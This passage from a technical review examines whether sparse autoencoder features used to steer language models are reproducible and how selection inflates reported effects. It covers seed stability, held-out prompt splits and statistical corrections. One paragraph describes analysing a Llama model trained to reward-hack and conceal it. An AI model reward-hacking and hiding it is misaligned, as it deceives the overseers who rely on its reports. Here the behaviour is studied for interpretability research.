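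To check that this could happen, the researchers built synthetic data in 32 dimensions from 80 ordinary features and 20 that lay in one plane. Autoencoders trained on this data recovered the ordinary features in nearly every run, but recovered those in the plane only about a quarter of the time. The researchers don't claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way, but if feature 5127 did, the model would have a reproducible region for apologies, and the direction in the paper would be one arbitrary choice within it.

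A convincing label is no substitute for retraining the SAE with a different seed. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared over a wide range of similarity thresholds, but the automatic explanations could still score highly.

### Making dictionaries agree

One way to get more reproducible features is to keep those that return across training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 with the highest seed stability and trained the resulting SAE briefly. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. However, the method requires several training runs instead of one, and the resulting SAE may be less useful for interventions. On a standard benchmark, it did slightly better than an ordinary SAE on the two tests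 of how well features describe text, but slightly worse on both tests that delete features to change what a classifier relies on (0.258 against 0.269, and 0.090 against 0.107). Some of its features also became less stable during the extra training.

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, keep every feature from several SAEs. They average the SAEs' reconstructions, and prove that this is the same as joining the dictionaries end to end and dividing each activation by the number of SAEs. They report better reconstruction and higher stability than a single SAE with equally many features. But the larger dictionary would make a steering search much harder. Eight copies of the chatbot's SAE would contain 131,072 features, giving the analyst eight times as many candidates. A stable apology feature would appear up to eight times, each time with an eighth of its usual activation,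 and deleting one copy would remove only an eighth of the signal. A second method, boosting, trains each SAE on what the previous ones failed to reconstruct. This reduces the duplication, but the dictionary still grows with every SAE.

Another approach is to build each dictionary direction as a weighted average of representative data points. *Archetypal SAE* (2025), a study of image models, reports much more stable dictionaries with this method. Brzozowski and Chung traced that stability to starting every run from the same representative points, which makes the dictionaries identical before training, and they stay close. With random starts, archetypal dictionaries ended up further apart than ordinary TopK ones (an average cosine distance of 0.35 against 0.17 after 50 million tokens). An ordinary SAE that started from the fixed points was more stable than the archetypal version and explained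 more variance, 91% against 76% on Pythia-160M. An ordinary SAE with a random start explained 94%.

If two training runs start from the same initialization and learn the same features, their agreement is only weak evidence that the data determine those features. Paulo and Belrose report, after asking the team at Google DeepMind, that every SAE in the public Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. Similarities between those SAEs may therefore partly reflect their shared initialization.

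*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* penalises large weights instead. On Pythia-70M, this raised the share of surviving features that passed the strict matching test from under 2% to about 35%. However, only 1,699 of 16,384 features survived in the SAE that the researchers used for steering. They steered with random surviving features on three prompts each, and the success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%. But the 13.0% figure excludes 115 of the 300 sampled features, because the labelling pipeline produced no valid explanation for them. If all of those count as failures, the rate is 8.0%, and most of the improvement disappears.

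### When the match does something else

All these measures compare vectors, but a person who steers wants to know whether the matched feature would have the same effect. Li (2026) tested this for deletion in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*. Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings, drew 128 features at random from each SAE, and matched each feature with a partner in each of the other four SAEs, giving 2,560 pairs per setting. For each pair, Li deleted the feature and its partner separately and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the change from deleting the original feature.

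In the three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of the pairs passed. None passed when Li shuffled the partners at random. Every pair that passed had encoder and decoder similarities both above 0.7, the usual threshold, but only 59%, 79% and 89% of the pairs above that threshold passed.

The reason is partly arithmetic. At the layer where the deletion takes place, the relative squared difference between two features' contributions is

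$$\epsilon = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of the directions, $\rho$ the similarity of the activations across tokens, and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths. Even if both features are active on exactly the same tokens and equally strongly, so that $r = \rho = 1$, a similarity of 0.7 gives a difference of 0.6, far above the limit of 0.25. The directions would need a similarity of at least 0.875. This quick calculation correctly predicted the outcome at the model's output for about 99% of pairs, so an analyst could use it to screen matches without running the rest of the model.

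Li found that combining features from the other SAE rarely makes up for the lack of a good partner, even though the runs agree on regions. In each setting, a weighted sum of all the features in the second dictionary rescued at most 11 of the hundreds or thousands of poorly matched pairs. Two dictionaries can cover the same region but activate their features on different tokens, in which case no fixed weighting reproduces the original deletion. Adding a constant steering vector doesn't depend on activations in this way, so combinations might work better there. Li didn't test steering by addition, and didn't test any language model.

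### A chosen feature isn't a typical one

Every figure so far describes features in general. The chatbot's analyst chose one particular feature by searching through 16,384 candidates, and its seed stability may be quite different from the average. No published study appears to have measured the seed stability of features selected by a steering search. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* and Li come close, since they study interventions as well as stability, but both sampled their features at random.

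Features selected for steering may be more stable than average. Searches favour features with clear labels, and stable features had perfect explanation scores 4.5 times as often as unstable ones. Lim and colleagues also looked for ways to predict stability from a single training run. Of the signs they tested, the best was crowding, the average similarity of a feature to its ten nearest neighbours. Crowded features were more likely to return, although the researchers had expected crowding to leave more room for arbitrary choices. Matched features responded to the same tokens, with a median activation correlation of 0.90. Khan and colleagues found that crowded features in some Gemma layers also needed less steering strength. If both patterns hold in one model, a quick steering search will tend to pick features that return.

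The search can also favor a feature that is less likely to return. When several sets of directions fit the data equally well, each training run learns its own set, and one direction in it may happen to closely match what the analyst's eight example texts have in common. The search then selects that feature by luck, and the next run may contain nothing like it.

How often a search returns an unstable feature depends on how strongly its selection is biased toward or against them. With 9.8% of features unstable, a search that was three times as likely to pick any given unstable feature as any given stable one would return an unstable feature 25% of the time. If it were a third as likely, it would return one 3.5% of the time.

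Lim and colleagues' method gives a quick first check on a single feature. It combines crowding with five other statistics, including how often and how strongly the feature is active. Given a feature that returned in both other runs and one that returned in neither, it ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency alone. Fitting the predictor requires retrained SAEs, but one fitted on Pythia-70M worked almost as well on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 it did worse than guessing until the researchers rescaled the statistics to the new model, which raised it to 77%. They fitted and tested it on unselected features, so the results don't show how selection affects reproducibility.

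A direct test would be simple. Researchers would write down a complete selection rule, including a fixed prompt for a language model to judge the labels, and use it to select a feature for each of perhaps 50 behaviours in one SAE. They would then retrain the SAE with new seeds and record how often the selected features had a match, compared with unselected features that are active equally often. The difference between the two rates is the effect of selection. Given Li's results, they should report it at a similarity of 0.9 as well as 0.7, and they should repeat the test from a few other starting SAEs in case the first was unusual. The same retrained SAEs serve all 50 behaviours, so the compute needed per behaviour is modest. Repeating the search in each retrained SAE would also show whether the matched feature is selected again.

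### How many retrainings a claim needs

An analyst with one feature to defend can retrain the SAE a few times and look for it. If the feature's seed stability is $p$ and the seeds are independent, the chance of finding a match in all of $n$ retrainings is $p^n$. Values of $p$ that make this chance less than 5% are hard to reconcile with a perfect record, so the lower limit at 95% confidence is the value that makes it exactly 5%:

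$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Matches found | Seed stability is at least |
|---|---|
| 2 in 2 | 0.22 |
| 5 in 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 in 10 | 0.74 |
| 20 in 20 | 0.86 |
| 59 in 59 | 0.95 |

The original SAE doesn't count as a match, because the analyst chose the feature from it. Five matches in five retrainings can't rule out a feature that goes missing in four runs out of ten. To show a seed stability of at least 0.95, the analyst needs 59 matches in 59 retrainings, or 92 in 93 if the feature is missing once. Studies with three seeds, such as Lim and colleagues', can estimate average stability over thousands of features quite well, but they show very little about any single feature.

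These limits assume that the analyst knows nothing about the feature beforehand. Suppose instead that 52% of features return with probability 0.99, 38% with probability 0.6 and 10% with probability 0.02, which reproduces the mean of 0.75 that Gerasimov and colleagues found. A randomly drawn feature that is matched in all five retrainings then has a 94% chance of belonging to the most stable group. This conclusion is much stronger, but it depends on the assumed mixture. If selecting features for steering changed the shares to 15%, 80% and 5%, the chance would be 70% with the same five matches.

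## Does the effect hold on fresh prompts and after correcting for selection?

A direction can reappear in every retrained SAE and still have a much smaller effect than the paper reports. The chatbot's analyst measured the drop in apologies on the same ten prompts she had used to choose feature 5127 and its strength. Measuring the effect on held-out prompts fixes this, but a steering search involves several successive choices, and each needs prompts that later steps don't reuse.

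### Three sets of prompts

In a sound design, the analyst starts by dividing the prompts into ranking, tuning and confirmation sets. The analyst compares activations on the ranking set to shortlist, say, ten features, then steers with each at three strengths on the tuning set and picks the best of the 30 combinations. Before opening the confirmation set, the analyst writes down the chosen feature and strength, the outcome measure and the rule for discarding gibberish. The analyst then runs the model on the confirmation set with and without steering and reports the result, whatever it is.

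Merging any two of the sets causes a different problem. If the tuning set is also the confirmation set, the winner's curse applies to all 30 combinations. Suppose every combination reduces apologies by 20 percentage points and the noise is 4 points. The best of the 30 will then measure about 28. With only one shortlisted feature, tuned at three strengths, the best would measure about 23. These are upper limits, because neighbouring strengths produce similar replies and so share some noise.

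Using the ranking set for confirmation creates a less obvious error. The apologetic replies are in that set because they contain an apology. Suppose the chatbot apologises to such customers 70% of the time. If the analyst generates new replies to the same prompts, about 30% will lack an apology even without steering. An analyst who compares the steered replies with the original ones will wrongly attribute that drop to the feature. Comparing them with new unsteered replies removes this error, but the search has still favoured features that suit these particular texts.

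Using the same prompts for ranking and tuning doesn't bias the final figure, because the confirmation prompts are still new, but it makes a bad choice of feature more likely. Three of the four apologetic replies were about lost parcels, so a feature for late deliveries could rank well on these prompts and also seem to steer well on them. Tuning on prompts about billing or broken products would expose the mistake early. Otherwise the analyst would discover it on the confirmation set and need new prompts to test another feature.

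The analyst may therefore use the confirmation set only once. If feature 5127 does poorly and the analyst tries feature 211 on the same prompts, the better of two equally good features will look about 2 points better than it is. After ten such attempts, the overestimate is about 6 points, because the analyst is now using the confirmation set to choose features.

Confirmation also takes little compute. Steering with 30 combinations on 100 tuning prompts requires 3,000 replies. A confirmation set of 400 prompts requires only 800, half of them unsteered, and is enough to estimate the share of steered replies with an apology to within about 5 percentage points.

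### What published studies split

In AxBench, Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 steering strengths on half of each concept's ten instructions and scored it on the other half. Without this split, the steering methods would have had an unfair advantage over prompting and fine-tuning, which have no steering strength to tune. Suppose the score of a steered answer varies between instructions with a standard deviation of 0.4. An average over five answers then has a standard error of 0.18. If all 14 strengths were equally good and their noise was independent, the best one would look about 0.3 better than it is on the five instructions used to choose it. That is nearly twice the SAE features' actual average score of 0.165, though the inflation would be smaller if neighbouring strengths produced similar answers.

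When Wu and colleagues used labelled data to choose features, they ranked them on a separate set of 144 texts per concept, which kept all three stages of that version of the test apart. Averaging over 500 concepts removes almost all the noise in the final scores, but each concept's score comes from only five instructions, so the results are weak evidence about any one feature. Picking the concept with the highest AxBench score is a new round of selection, so that score doesn't prove that the concept's feature works unless separate data confirms it.

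Guo and colleagues ranked features on 7,063 prompts and measured their effects on 1,755 others. But they used the evaluation prompts to set the size of their steering steps, so they call their steering comparisons descriptive. Deleting a feature avoids this problem because there is no strength to set. In one deletion test, which they planned after seeing their main results but before running it, they chose up to ten features per task on some prompts and deleted them together on others. The advantage of choosing features by gradient, which predicts their effects, carried over to the held-out prompts. In every combination of model and task, sets chosen this way had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients.

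Two other 2026 studies separate the stages more fully. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses different parts of its data to train, label and test SAE features.

In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) divided a million detector events into five sets. They used two to train and check the SAE, one to find features, one to confirm what those features respond to, and one for interventions.

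| Study | Ranking features | Setting the strength | Measuring the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, features chosen with labels | 144 texts per concept | 5 instructions | 5 other instructions |
| Guo and colleagues, steering | 7,063 prompts | 1,755 other prompts | the same 1,755 prompts |
| Guo and colleagues, deletion | 7,063 prompts | not needed | 1,755 other prompts |
| *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* | 20% of the data | not needed | another 20% |
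| Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues | 7% of the events | not needed | 6% for meaning, 2% for interventions |

The layer, the number of features and the choice among finalists matter as much as steering strength, but many researchers treat strength as the only thing that needs tuning. These other choices are the most likely to be made and scored on the same prompts. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares several ways of building a steering vector. For the SAE method, it takes the features that are active across a whole batch of examples, evaluates each one in the same way as the other methods' vectors, and records the best performer. Unless the final score comes from separate prompts, it is the maximum over all the candidate features, which gives the SAE method an advantage over any method with only one vector.

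The same question arises in speech recognition, where OpenAI's Whisper sometimes transcribes words from recordings that contain no speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) varies the steering strength and the number of features, then compares methods by their best results on the test datasets. *AudioSAE* (2026) steers with the 100 top-ranked features, the number that worked best. At moderate strength, this reduced Whisper's false detections of speech from 37% to 11% on average over three collections of sounds, while word errors on real speech rose from 5.1% to 5.5%. The features came from one of those collections, so the other two provide better evidence that the effect carries over to new sounds. But those two are not fully held out if their results were used to choose the number of features.

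A drop from 37% to 11% is too large to come from choosing among a few settings. The split matters more when comparing methods, because the margins between them are small.

### What survives on fresh data

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* measures how often a feature's label predicts its effect on data that played no part in choosing it. The study uses two small Pythia models, with SAEs at two layers of each. It labels each feature with the next token that is most over-represented when the feature is active, and takes the 150 most strongly enriched features from each SAE. It then deletes each feature on new text and checks whether predictions of the labelled token suffer more than other predictions:

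$$S_f = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}}{\mathrm{SE}\left[\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}\right]}$$

Here $\Delta L_C$ is the increase in prediction error where the labelled token comes next, $\Delta L_{\neg C}$ is the increase everywhere else, and SE is the standard error of the difference. A feature passes if $S_f$ is above 1.96 and deleting it worsens predictions of its labelled token.

Of the 405 features with enough data and a suitable control, 45% (roughly 180) passed. Among control features with other labels that were active about as often and as strongly, 0.5% passed. About 2.5% of features with no specific effect would pass by chance, or ten of the 405, so nearly all of the passes are real. The 45% figure is less certain, with a 95% interval from 29% to 58%, because many of the features have the same label and are not independent tests.

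The test may have missed the effects of some features that failed. To check, the study deleted directions that should affect the labelled token because they follow its gradient. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of these, and 40% of the chosen features passed, so missed effects explain only a small part of the failures there. In the larger model, these control directions often had the wrong effect, and the test's sensitivity is unknown. The pass rate also depended on the kind of intervention. When the study switched features on where they were normally inactive, 65% passed.

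Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues studied a model that estimates the direction of neutrinos from flashes of light in Antarctic ice. They found features for properties such as event brightness and signal quality, and these held up on new events, against matched controls and in SAEs trained with other seeds. But deleting or overwriting the features, singly or in groups, left the predicted direction essentially unchanged. By comparison, replacing the whole activation with its average moved the prediction by 56 degrees.

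The researchers then trained a second output on the same activations to predict the size of the error in the direction. This output did depend on the brightness and quality features. A feature can therefore pass every test of what it responds to and still affect only some outputs, so the confirmation set has to measure the behaviour that the paper makes claims about.

### When a real effect looks like the right one

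Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, tried to make Qwen3.6-27B better at refusing questions it can't answer correctly while still answering the ones it can. Ferrando and colleagues had found features in a small Gemma model that distinguish entities the model can recall facts about from ones it can't. Vicentino found the same kind of feature in the middle layers of Qwen, a much larger model. The best one, at layer 31, had an AUROC of 0.814 (95% interval 0.731 to 0.898).

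That interval accounts for the noise in measuring one feature, but not for the search that found it. Its width suggests a test on roughly 50 known and 50 unknown entities. If all of the dictionary's roughly 65,000 features were useless but active often enough to vary, the best would score about 0.75 by luck on so few examples. Most SAE features are inactive on most texts and would stay close to 0.5, so the best score from luck would probably be lower than 0.75. Still, if the same examples were used to pick the feature and to score it, part of its score above chance comes from selection.

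A logistic regression on the activations scored 0.887, with an interval from 0.823 to 0.941, and a classifier based on the difference of averages scored 0.859. Vicentino calls the feature statistically indistinguishable from both, but the intervals are so wide that the regression could be better than the feature by 0.1 or more.

Steering with the single best feature had no effect on how well refusals matched the model's knowledge. Deleting 200 features at once did, and the result was four to eight standard deviations from those of deleting random sets of 200, enough to pass any correction for multiple comparisons. But the deletion also made answers less accurate. When Vicentino had a Claude model check the answers about entities the tested model was supposed to know, wrong answers had risen from 62% to 77% and correct ones had fallen from 8% to zero.

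Answers of either kind rose from 70% to 77%. If the other replies were refusals, the model refused less often when asked about familiar entities, and a measure that only counts refusals would record this as better calibration even though the model was making up more answers. Revealing the problem required a different outcome measure, because the effect was real and would probably have appeared on fresh prompts too. The model answered correctly only 8% of the time even before the intervention, which is another reason to be cautious about the original measure.

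### Corrections for associations

Researchers who correct for the number of features they searched often apply the correction to the test of what a feature responds to and don't test its effect on the output. One independent analyst did this with a Llama 3.3 70B model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward signal and to hide that it was doing so. The analyst compared 3,573 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same prompt, but one hid the objective and the other admitted it. With 65,536 features, the Bonferroni cut-off for the p-value was 0.00000076, and 43 features passed.

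One of them, feature 6725, had a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻³⁰. With so many replies, that corresponds to a difference of only about 0.27 standard deviations. If the activations roughly follow a bell curve, a random concealing reply activates the feature more than a random confessing one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A feature with a rate of 53% would also have passed the cut-off. Feature 6725 often fired on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model". The analyst did not delete any of the features or steer with them. The p-value therefore rules out luck, but it gives no reason to expect that suppressing the feature would make the model more honest.

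Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a more elaborate correction called Model-X knockoffs. It creates a fake counterpart for every feature and checks how often the fakes score higher than the real features. Enkhbayar looked for features related to sentiment in Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences that people had labelled positive or negative. The method has four steps.

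1. Generate a random copy, or knockoff, of each feature's activations. The copies must have the same correlations with each other and with the other features as the originals do, and the procedure that makes them never looks at the labels. Swapping a feature with its copy should leave the overall statistical pattern of the activations unchanged.
2. Fit one model that predicts the labels from all the originals and copies together. Enkhbayar used a logistic regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero.
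3. Subtract the size of each copy's coefficient from the size of the original's to get a score, $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$. If feature $j$ is useless, the original and the copy are interchangeable, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive.
4. Keep the features whose score is at least $\tau$, the smallest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -\tau\}}{\max\left(1,\ \#\{j : W_j \ge \tau\}\right)} \le q$$

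The number of features scoring far below zero is used to estimate how many useless ones score equally far above it, and $q$ is the acceptable false discovery rate. With $q$ at 10%, Enkhbayar's threshold was 0.158, and 129 of the 512 features tested scored above it. At most 11 can have scored below −0.158, because the method adds one to that count before dividing by 129, and 12/129 is 9.3% while 13/129 is just over 10%.

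The guarantee requires copies that are hard to tell apart from the real features, and these are easy to tell apart. Enkhbayar drew them from a multivariate normal distribution, whereas an SAE feature is never negative and is usually exactly zero. Feature 26371, which had the third-highest score, was active on only 5.2% of the sentences, but its copy would have a different value on every sentence, often a negative one. A useless feature therefore doesn't have an even chance of beating its copy, and the true false discovery rate could be above or below 10%. A simple first check would be to run the whole procedure on shuffled labels, where it should select nothing at least 90% of the time.

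Enkhbayar also drew the random copies only once. Another draw would produce a somewhat different list of features, but we don't know how different. The evidence that the selected features matter is a classifier's 77.4% accuracy on the same sentences it was fitted to. The paper gives this figure in one place for a classifier that uses only the selected features, and in another for one that uses all the features and their copies.

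Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active of 32,768 features and concludes that about 25% carry information about sentiment and 75% don't. Because only the most active features were tested, these percentages don't describe the whole dictionary. A feature can also miss the threshold and still carry information about sentiment. Knockoffs test whether a feature adds information beyond all the others, so when a concept is split across near-duplicate features, each may add little even though together they predict the label well.

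A more basic limitation for steering is that the test measures only which activations are associated with the labels people gave the reviews, not how the features affect the model's output.

Knockoffs are also unsuited to a claim about one feature. Because of the 1 in the numerator, the procedure selects either no features or at least ten at a false discovery rate of 10%, and the minimum rises to 20 at 5%. If only six features matter, it will usually select none.

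### Corrections for interventions

It is better to apply the correction to the effects of interventions. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the effects of deleting features that respond to just one token. The expected effect of deleting such a feature is easy to state.

Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, replaces p-values with e-values. An e-value measures evidence and averages at most 1 if the feature has no effect, so a value of 100 is unlikely by chance. Khera updates each feature's e-value after every deletion experiment and can stop at any time. To limit the false discovery rate to $\alpha$ among $K$ candidates, the procedure keeps the $k$ features with the highest e-values, where $k$ is the largest number for which all of them reach $K/(\alpha k)$.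 Khera tested features in GPT-2 on completing sentences about two people. In a typical one, Mary and John visit a shop, John hands over a drink, and the model has to supply the name of the person who receives it. At a false discovery rate of 5%, six of 89 candidates passed, so each had an e-value of at least 89/(0.05 × 6), or about 297. Five of the six already had published interpretations that fit the task.

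Gaussian knockoffs selected no features on the same data. If Khera also ran them at 5%, where they must select at least 20 features or none, that minimum could fully explain the result. The e-value procedure can select a single feature if its e-value reaches 1,780.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, deals with another habit that invalidates ordinary intervals, which is to watch the results come in and stop when they look good. If a feature has no effect and the analyst tests it at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches of prompts, the chance that it passes at least once is about 19%. Asiaee's remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each number of prompts, that all contain the true value at once with 95% probability. The analyst can then stop at any point. For a score between 0 and 1, the simplest version extends the average after $n$ prompts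 by $b_n$ in each direction:

$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

The total error allowed is $\delta = 0.05$, and $\delta_n$ is the share assigned to the interval after prompt $n$. The shares shrink as $n$ grows and add up to $\delta$. After 1,000 prompts, the interval extends 9.5 percentage points either way, compared with 4.3 for the same type of interval with the number of prompts fixed in advance.

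A second version is much more efficient. It imagines a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets against a claim that the true average is $m$. After $n$ prompts with scores $Y_1, \dots, Y_n$, the gambler has

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(1 + \lambda_t\,(Y_t - m)\bigr)$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the size of the bet, chosen before seeing $Y_t$. If the claim is true, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so the analyst can reject the claim as soon as that happens.

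Suppose the chatbot's analyst wants to show that steering removes more than half of the apologies. Each new prompt scores 1 if the apology disappears and 0 if it stays, $m$ is 0.5, and the gambler always bets 0.5. A success multiplies the money by 1.25 and a failure by 0.75. Fourteen successes in a row would be enough to show the effect. If steering works 80% of the time, the analyst needs about 25 prompts, compared with about 71 for the simpler version. In Asiaee's own experiments, the betting version typically needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs. In one, it took 102 prompts instead of 1,875 to certify that a set of 13 GPT-2 components restores at least 90% of a behaviour.

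Stopping early doesn't correct for selection, which Asiaee treats separately. The simplest correction for choosing the best of $K$ candidates is Bonferroni, which divides $\delta$ by $K$. In the betting version, this raises the target from 20 units to $20K$. With 30 combinations of feature and strength, the target is 600, and the feature that works 80% of the time reaches it after about 53 prompts. With all 16,384 features in the dictionary, it takes about 105. The correction adds few prompts per feature, but testing every feature on 105 prompts would take 1.7 million replies. Asiaee therefore suggests dropping clearly inferior candidates along the way, or controlling the false discovery rate instead. Asiaee also recommends publishing the uncorrected estimate next to the corrected interval, so readers can see how much the selection matters.

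Asiaee tested the method on a small image classifier and on GPT-2 components, but not on SAE features. Mathematically, it could also be applied to steering, as long as the score has fixed limits. The analyst could then go through the confirmation set one prompt at a time and stop when the evidence is strong enough. But changing the feature, the strength or the outcome measure along the way would require a new test with new prompts.

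The certificate also covers only the prompts and interventions that the analyst named in advance. In one of Asiaee's experiments, a simplified version of the image classifier gave the same answer as the original in 99% of tests when each internal unit had a 10% chance of being altered, but in only 69% when the chance was 50%. Similarly, a certificate for an effect on polite complaints at strength −8 would not cover angry complaints, or the same polite ones at −16.

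## Do other reasonable analysis choices lead to the same feature?

Held-out prompts can confirm that feature 5127 reduces apologies, but they don't show whether another analyst would have chosen it. A second analyst might write different example replies, rank the features by another score or search another layer. The forking-paths argument is that such choices weaken the evidence even when each one is defensible. Researchers can find out how often these choices lead to a different feature by giving several analysts the same problem and comparing the features they choose.

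### Ten agents search one dictionary

Tan and colleagues in effect ran such an experiment, although their aim was to compare the skill of AI agents. Ten agents each did 20 search tasks three times, for 600 searches in total. The tasks covered 17 concepts, three of which were searched for in two layers. For a given task, every agent had the same model, layer, dictionary and description. The agents wrote their own test texts, chose which features to compare and decided when to stop. So when two searches for the same task ended in different features, the agents' choices were the reason.

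The table shows one round of searches for a Portuguese feature. The AUROC comes from eight Portuguese sentences and twelve control texts that the agents never saw. The steering score, out of 100, comes from 20 instructions.

| Feature | Chosen by | AUROC | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41424 | Kimi K3, human experts | 1.00 | 85.0 |
| 49607 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.00 | 88.8 |
| 27283 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.96 | 84.4 |
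| 68458 | Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6, GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0 |
| 114418 | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 84579 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.70 | 0 |

Among the ten agents, only six of the 45 possible pairs chose the same feature. Seven agents chose a feature that never made the model answer in Portuguese. Those features were also mediocre at separating the texts, so a better activation test would have shown that they were poor choices. Claude Opus 5 submitted its feature even though it had measured a stronger response to an English translation (4.50) than to the Portuguese original (3.81). That was a mistake, so it is little evidence about the effect of defensible analysis choices.

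The three successful agents found three different features that all turn the model's answers into Portuguese. A steering test would have ruled out the other seven choices, but it couldn't have shown which of these three is "the" Portuguese feature. The three features also respond to different text. For example, an English passage about the Portuguese language strongly activates the experts' feature but doesn't activate Sol's.

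Sol's feature is also weak. On Portuguese text, roughly 640 other features are typically more active. When Sol retrieved the 80 most active features for each of eight Portuguese passages, none of the lists included this one. It appeared only after Sol extended the lists to 500. Whether the search could find the feature therefore depended on the length of the lists, which a write-up could easily omit.

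Tan and colleagues don't count how many of the 600 choices separated the texts well but failed to steer. Many probably did, since the agents averaged between 83 and 93 out of 100 for separating texts but between 21 and 31 for steering.

When the same agent ran the search three times for each task, it chose the same feature all three times for only 20–55% of the tasks, depending on the agent. Differences in skill can't explain this, because only the randomness in the agent's text generation changed between searches. The differences also affect steering. Grok 4.6 had an average steering score of 31.5, but taking the best of its three searches for each task raises the average to 46.0. Part of the increase is luck, because the best search was chosen and scored on the same 20 instructions.

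Some disagreements were matters of judgement. In the searches for real-estate listings, Sol and Grok rejected feature 84434 because it also responded to advertisements for other things. Kimi accepted it because it covered more kinds of listing. Of nine searches by these three agents, seven ended in feature 17219, one in 84434, and none in the feature the experts chose.

Both of the agents' features brought listings into the output far more than the experts' feature did (90 and 94 out of 100, against 39), but the benchmark tuned the steering strength for the agents' features and kept it fixed for the experts'. Steering with feature 17219 ruined 32.5% of the answers, and steering with feature 84434 ruined 52.5%. An analyst who values strong effects and one who values readable output would pick different features from the same measurements.

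The ten agents are less independent than ten separate laboratories would be, because they probably learned from similar text and six of them come from two companies. Most human analysts would try steering with a feature before choosing it, but the agents couldn't, so the experiment probably overstates how many useless features reach publication. It offers better evidence that several features can pass the same tests.

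### Ranking rules

Liu and colleagues compared four ranking rules on the same activations, steering with large sets of features. One rule ranks features by the difference in average activation between the two groups of texts, and another by the difference in how often they are active. A third requires both differences to be large. The last uses mutual information, which measures how much a feature's activation reveals about the behaviour. The table gives the percentage of successful outputs.

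| Ranking rule | Sentiment, Llama-2-7B | Sentiment, Gemma-2-2B | Detoxification, Llama-2-7B | Detoxification, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 59.7 | 46.9 | 80.8 | 73.8 |
| Frequency | 47.4 | 47.6 | 73.1 | 72.9 |
| Both | 45.1 | 50.0 | 72.3 | 73.7 |
| Mutual information | 65.6 | 44.4 | 76.6 | 71.3 |

For sentiment, mutual information was the best rule on Llama and the worst on Gemma. The choice of rule made a difference of 20 points on one model and less than 6 on the other, so results on one model are a poor guide to results on another.

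Liu and colleagues also tested whether the top-ranked features are the best for steering. They kept the top 50, drew another 50 at random from positions 51 to 150, and repeated the draw 32 times. Some of these sets steered Gemma better than the top 100 did. This is weak evidence against the ranking by itself, because a few of 32 random sets could do better by chance even if the ranking were good.

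Their method, Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection, provides a stronger test. It starts with a larger pool, such as the top few hundred features, and works down the ranking. Each time it accepts a feature, it also accepts the feature's nearest neighbours in the pool by cosine similarity, until the set is full. It includes neighbours because a concept may have split into several features, only some of which rank highly. It weights each neighbour by its highest similarity to any accepted feature, so a similarity of 0.4 multiplies the neighbour's usual strength by 0.4.

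On the two models, this beat the plain ranking in all 24 combinations of model, rule and task. The p-value was below 0.1 in 17 of them, compared with the two or three expected by chance. Most gains were smaller than 2 percentage points, and the largest was from 80.8% to 85.3%. Neighbours also worked better than random features from the same pool. So some lower-ranked features are more useful than the higher-ranked ones they replace, at least as members of a large set.

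A set of 100 features can still be useful if a few are badly chosen, but an analyst who publishes one feature depends on that single choice. Liu and colleagues used average activation to rank features for detoxifying Gemma's output. The top three had labels about art and design, differing perspectives in relationships, and medical test results, and the fourth was labelled "expressions of strong frustration or anger". An analyst who trusts the score would start with the art feature, while one who reads the labels would skip to the fourth.

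Rules that rank features by their effect on the output can disagree as well. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared the output score, which measures how far a feature promotes its own listed tokens, with a new rule based on token confidence. For a next-token distribution $p$, token confidence is the average negative log-probability of the $k$ likeliest tokens, and the rule looks at how much it changes when the researcher amplifies a feature:

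$$C_k(p) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j, \qquad \Delta C_k = C_k(p_{\text{steered}}) - C_k(p_{\text{unsteered}})$$

Suppose $k$ is 2 and the two likeliest tokens have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, so $C_2$ is 1.26. If amplifying feature 5127 gives "sorry" a probability of 0.9 and the runner-up 0.02, $C_2$ rises by 0.75 to 2.01. Wang and colleagues interpret a rise as a sign of less certainty, but in this example the model has become more certain. This error doesn't affect which features they select, because they keep those with the largest changes in either direction.

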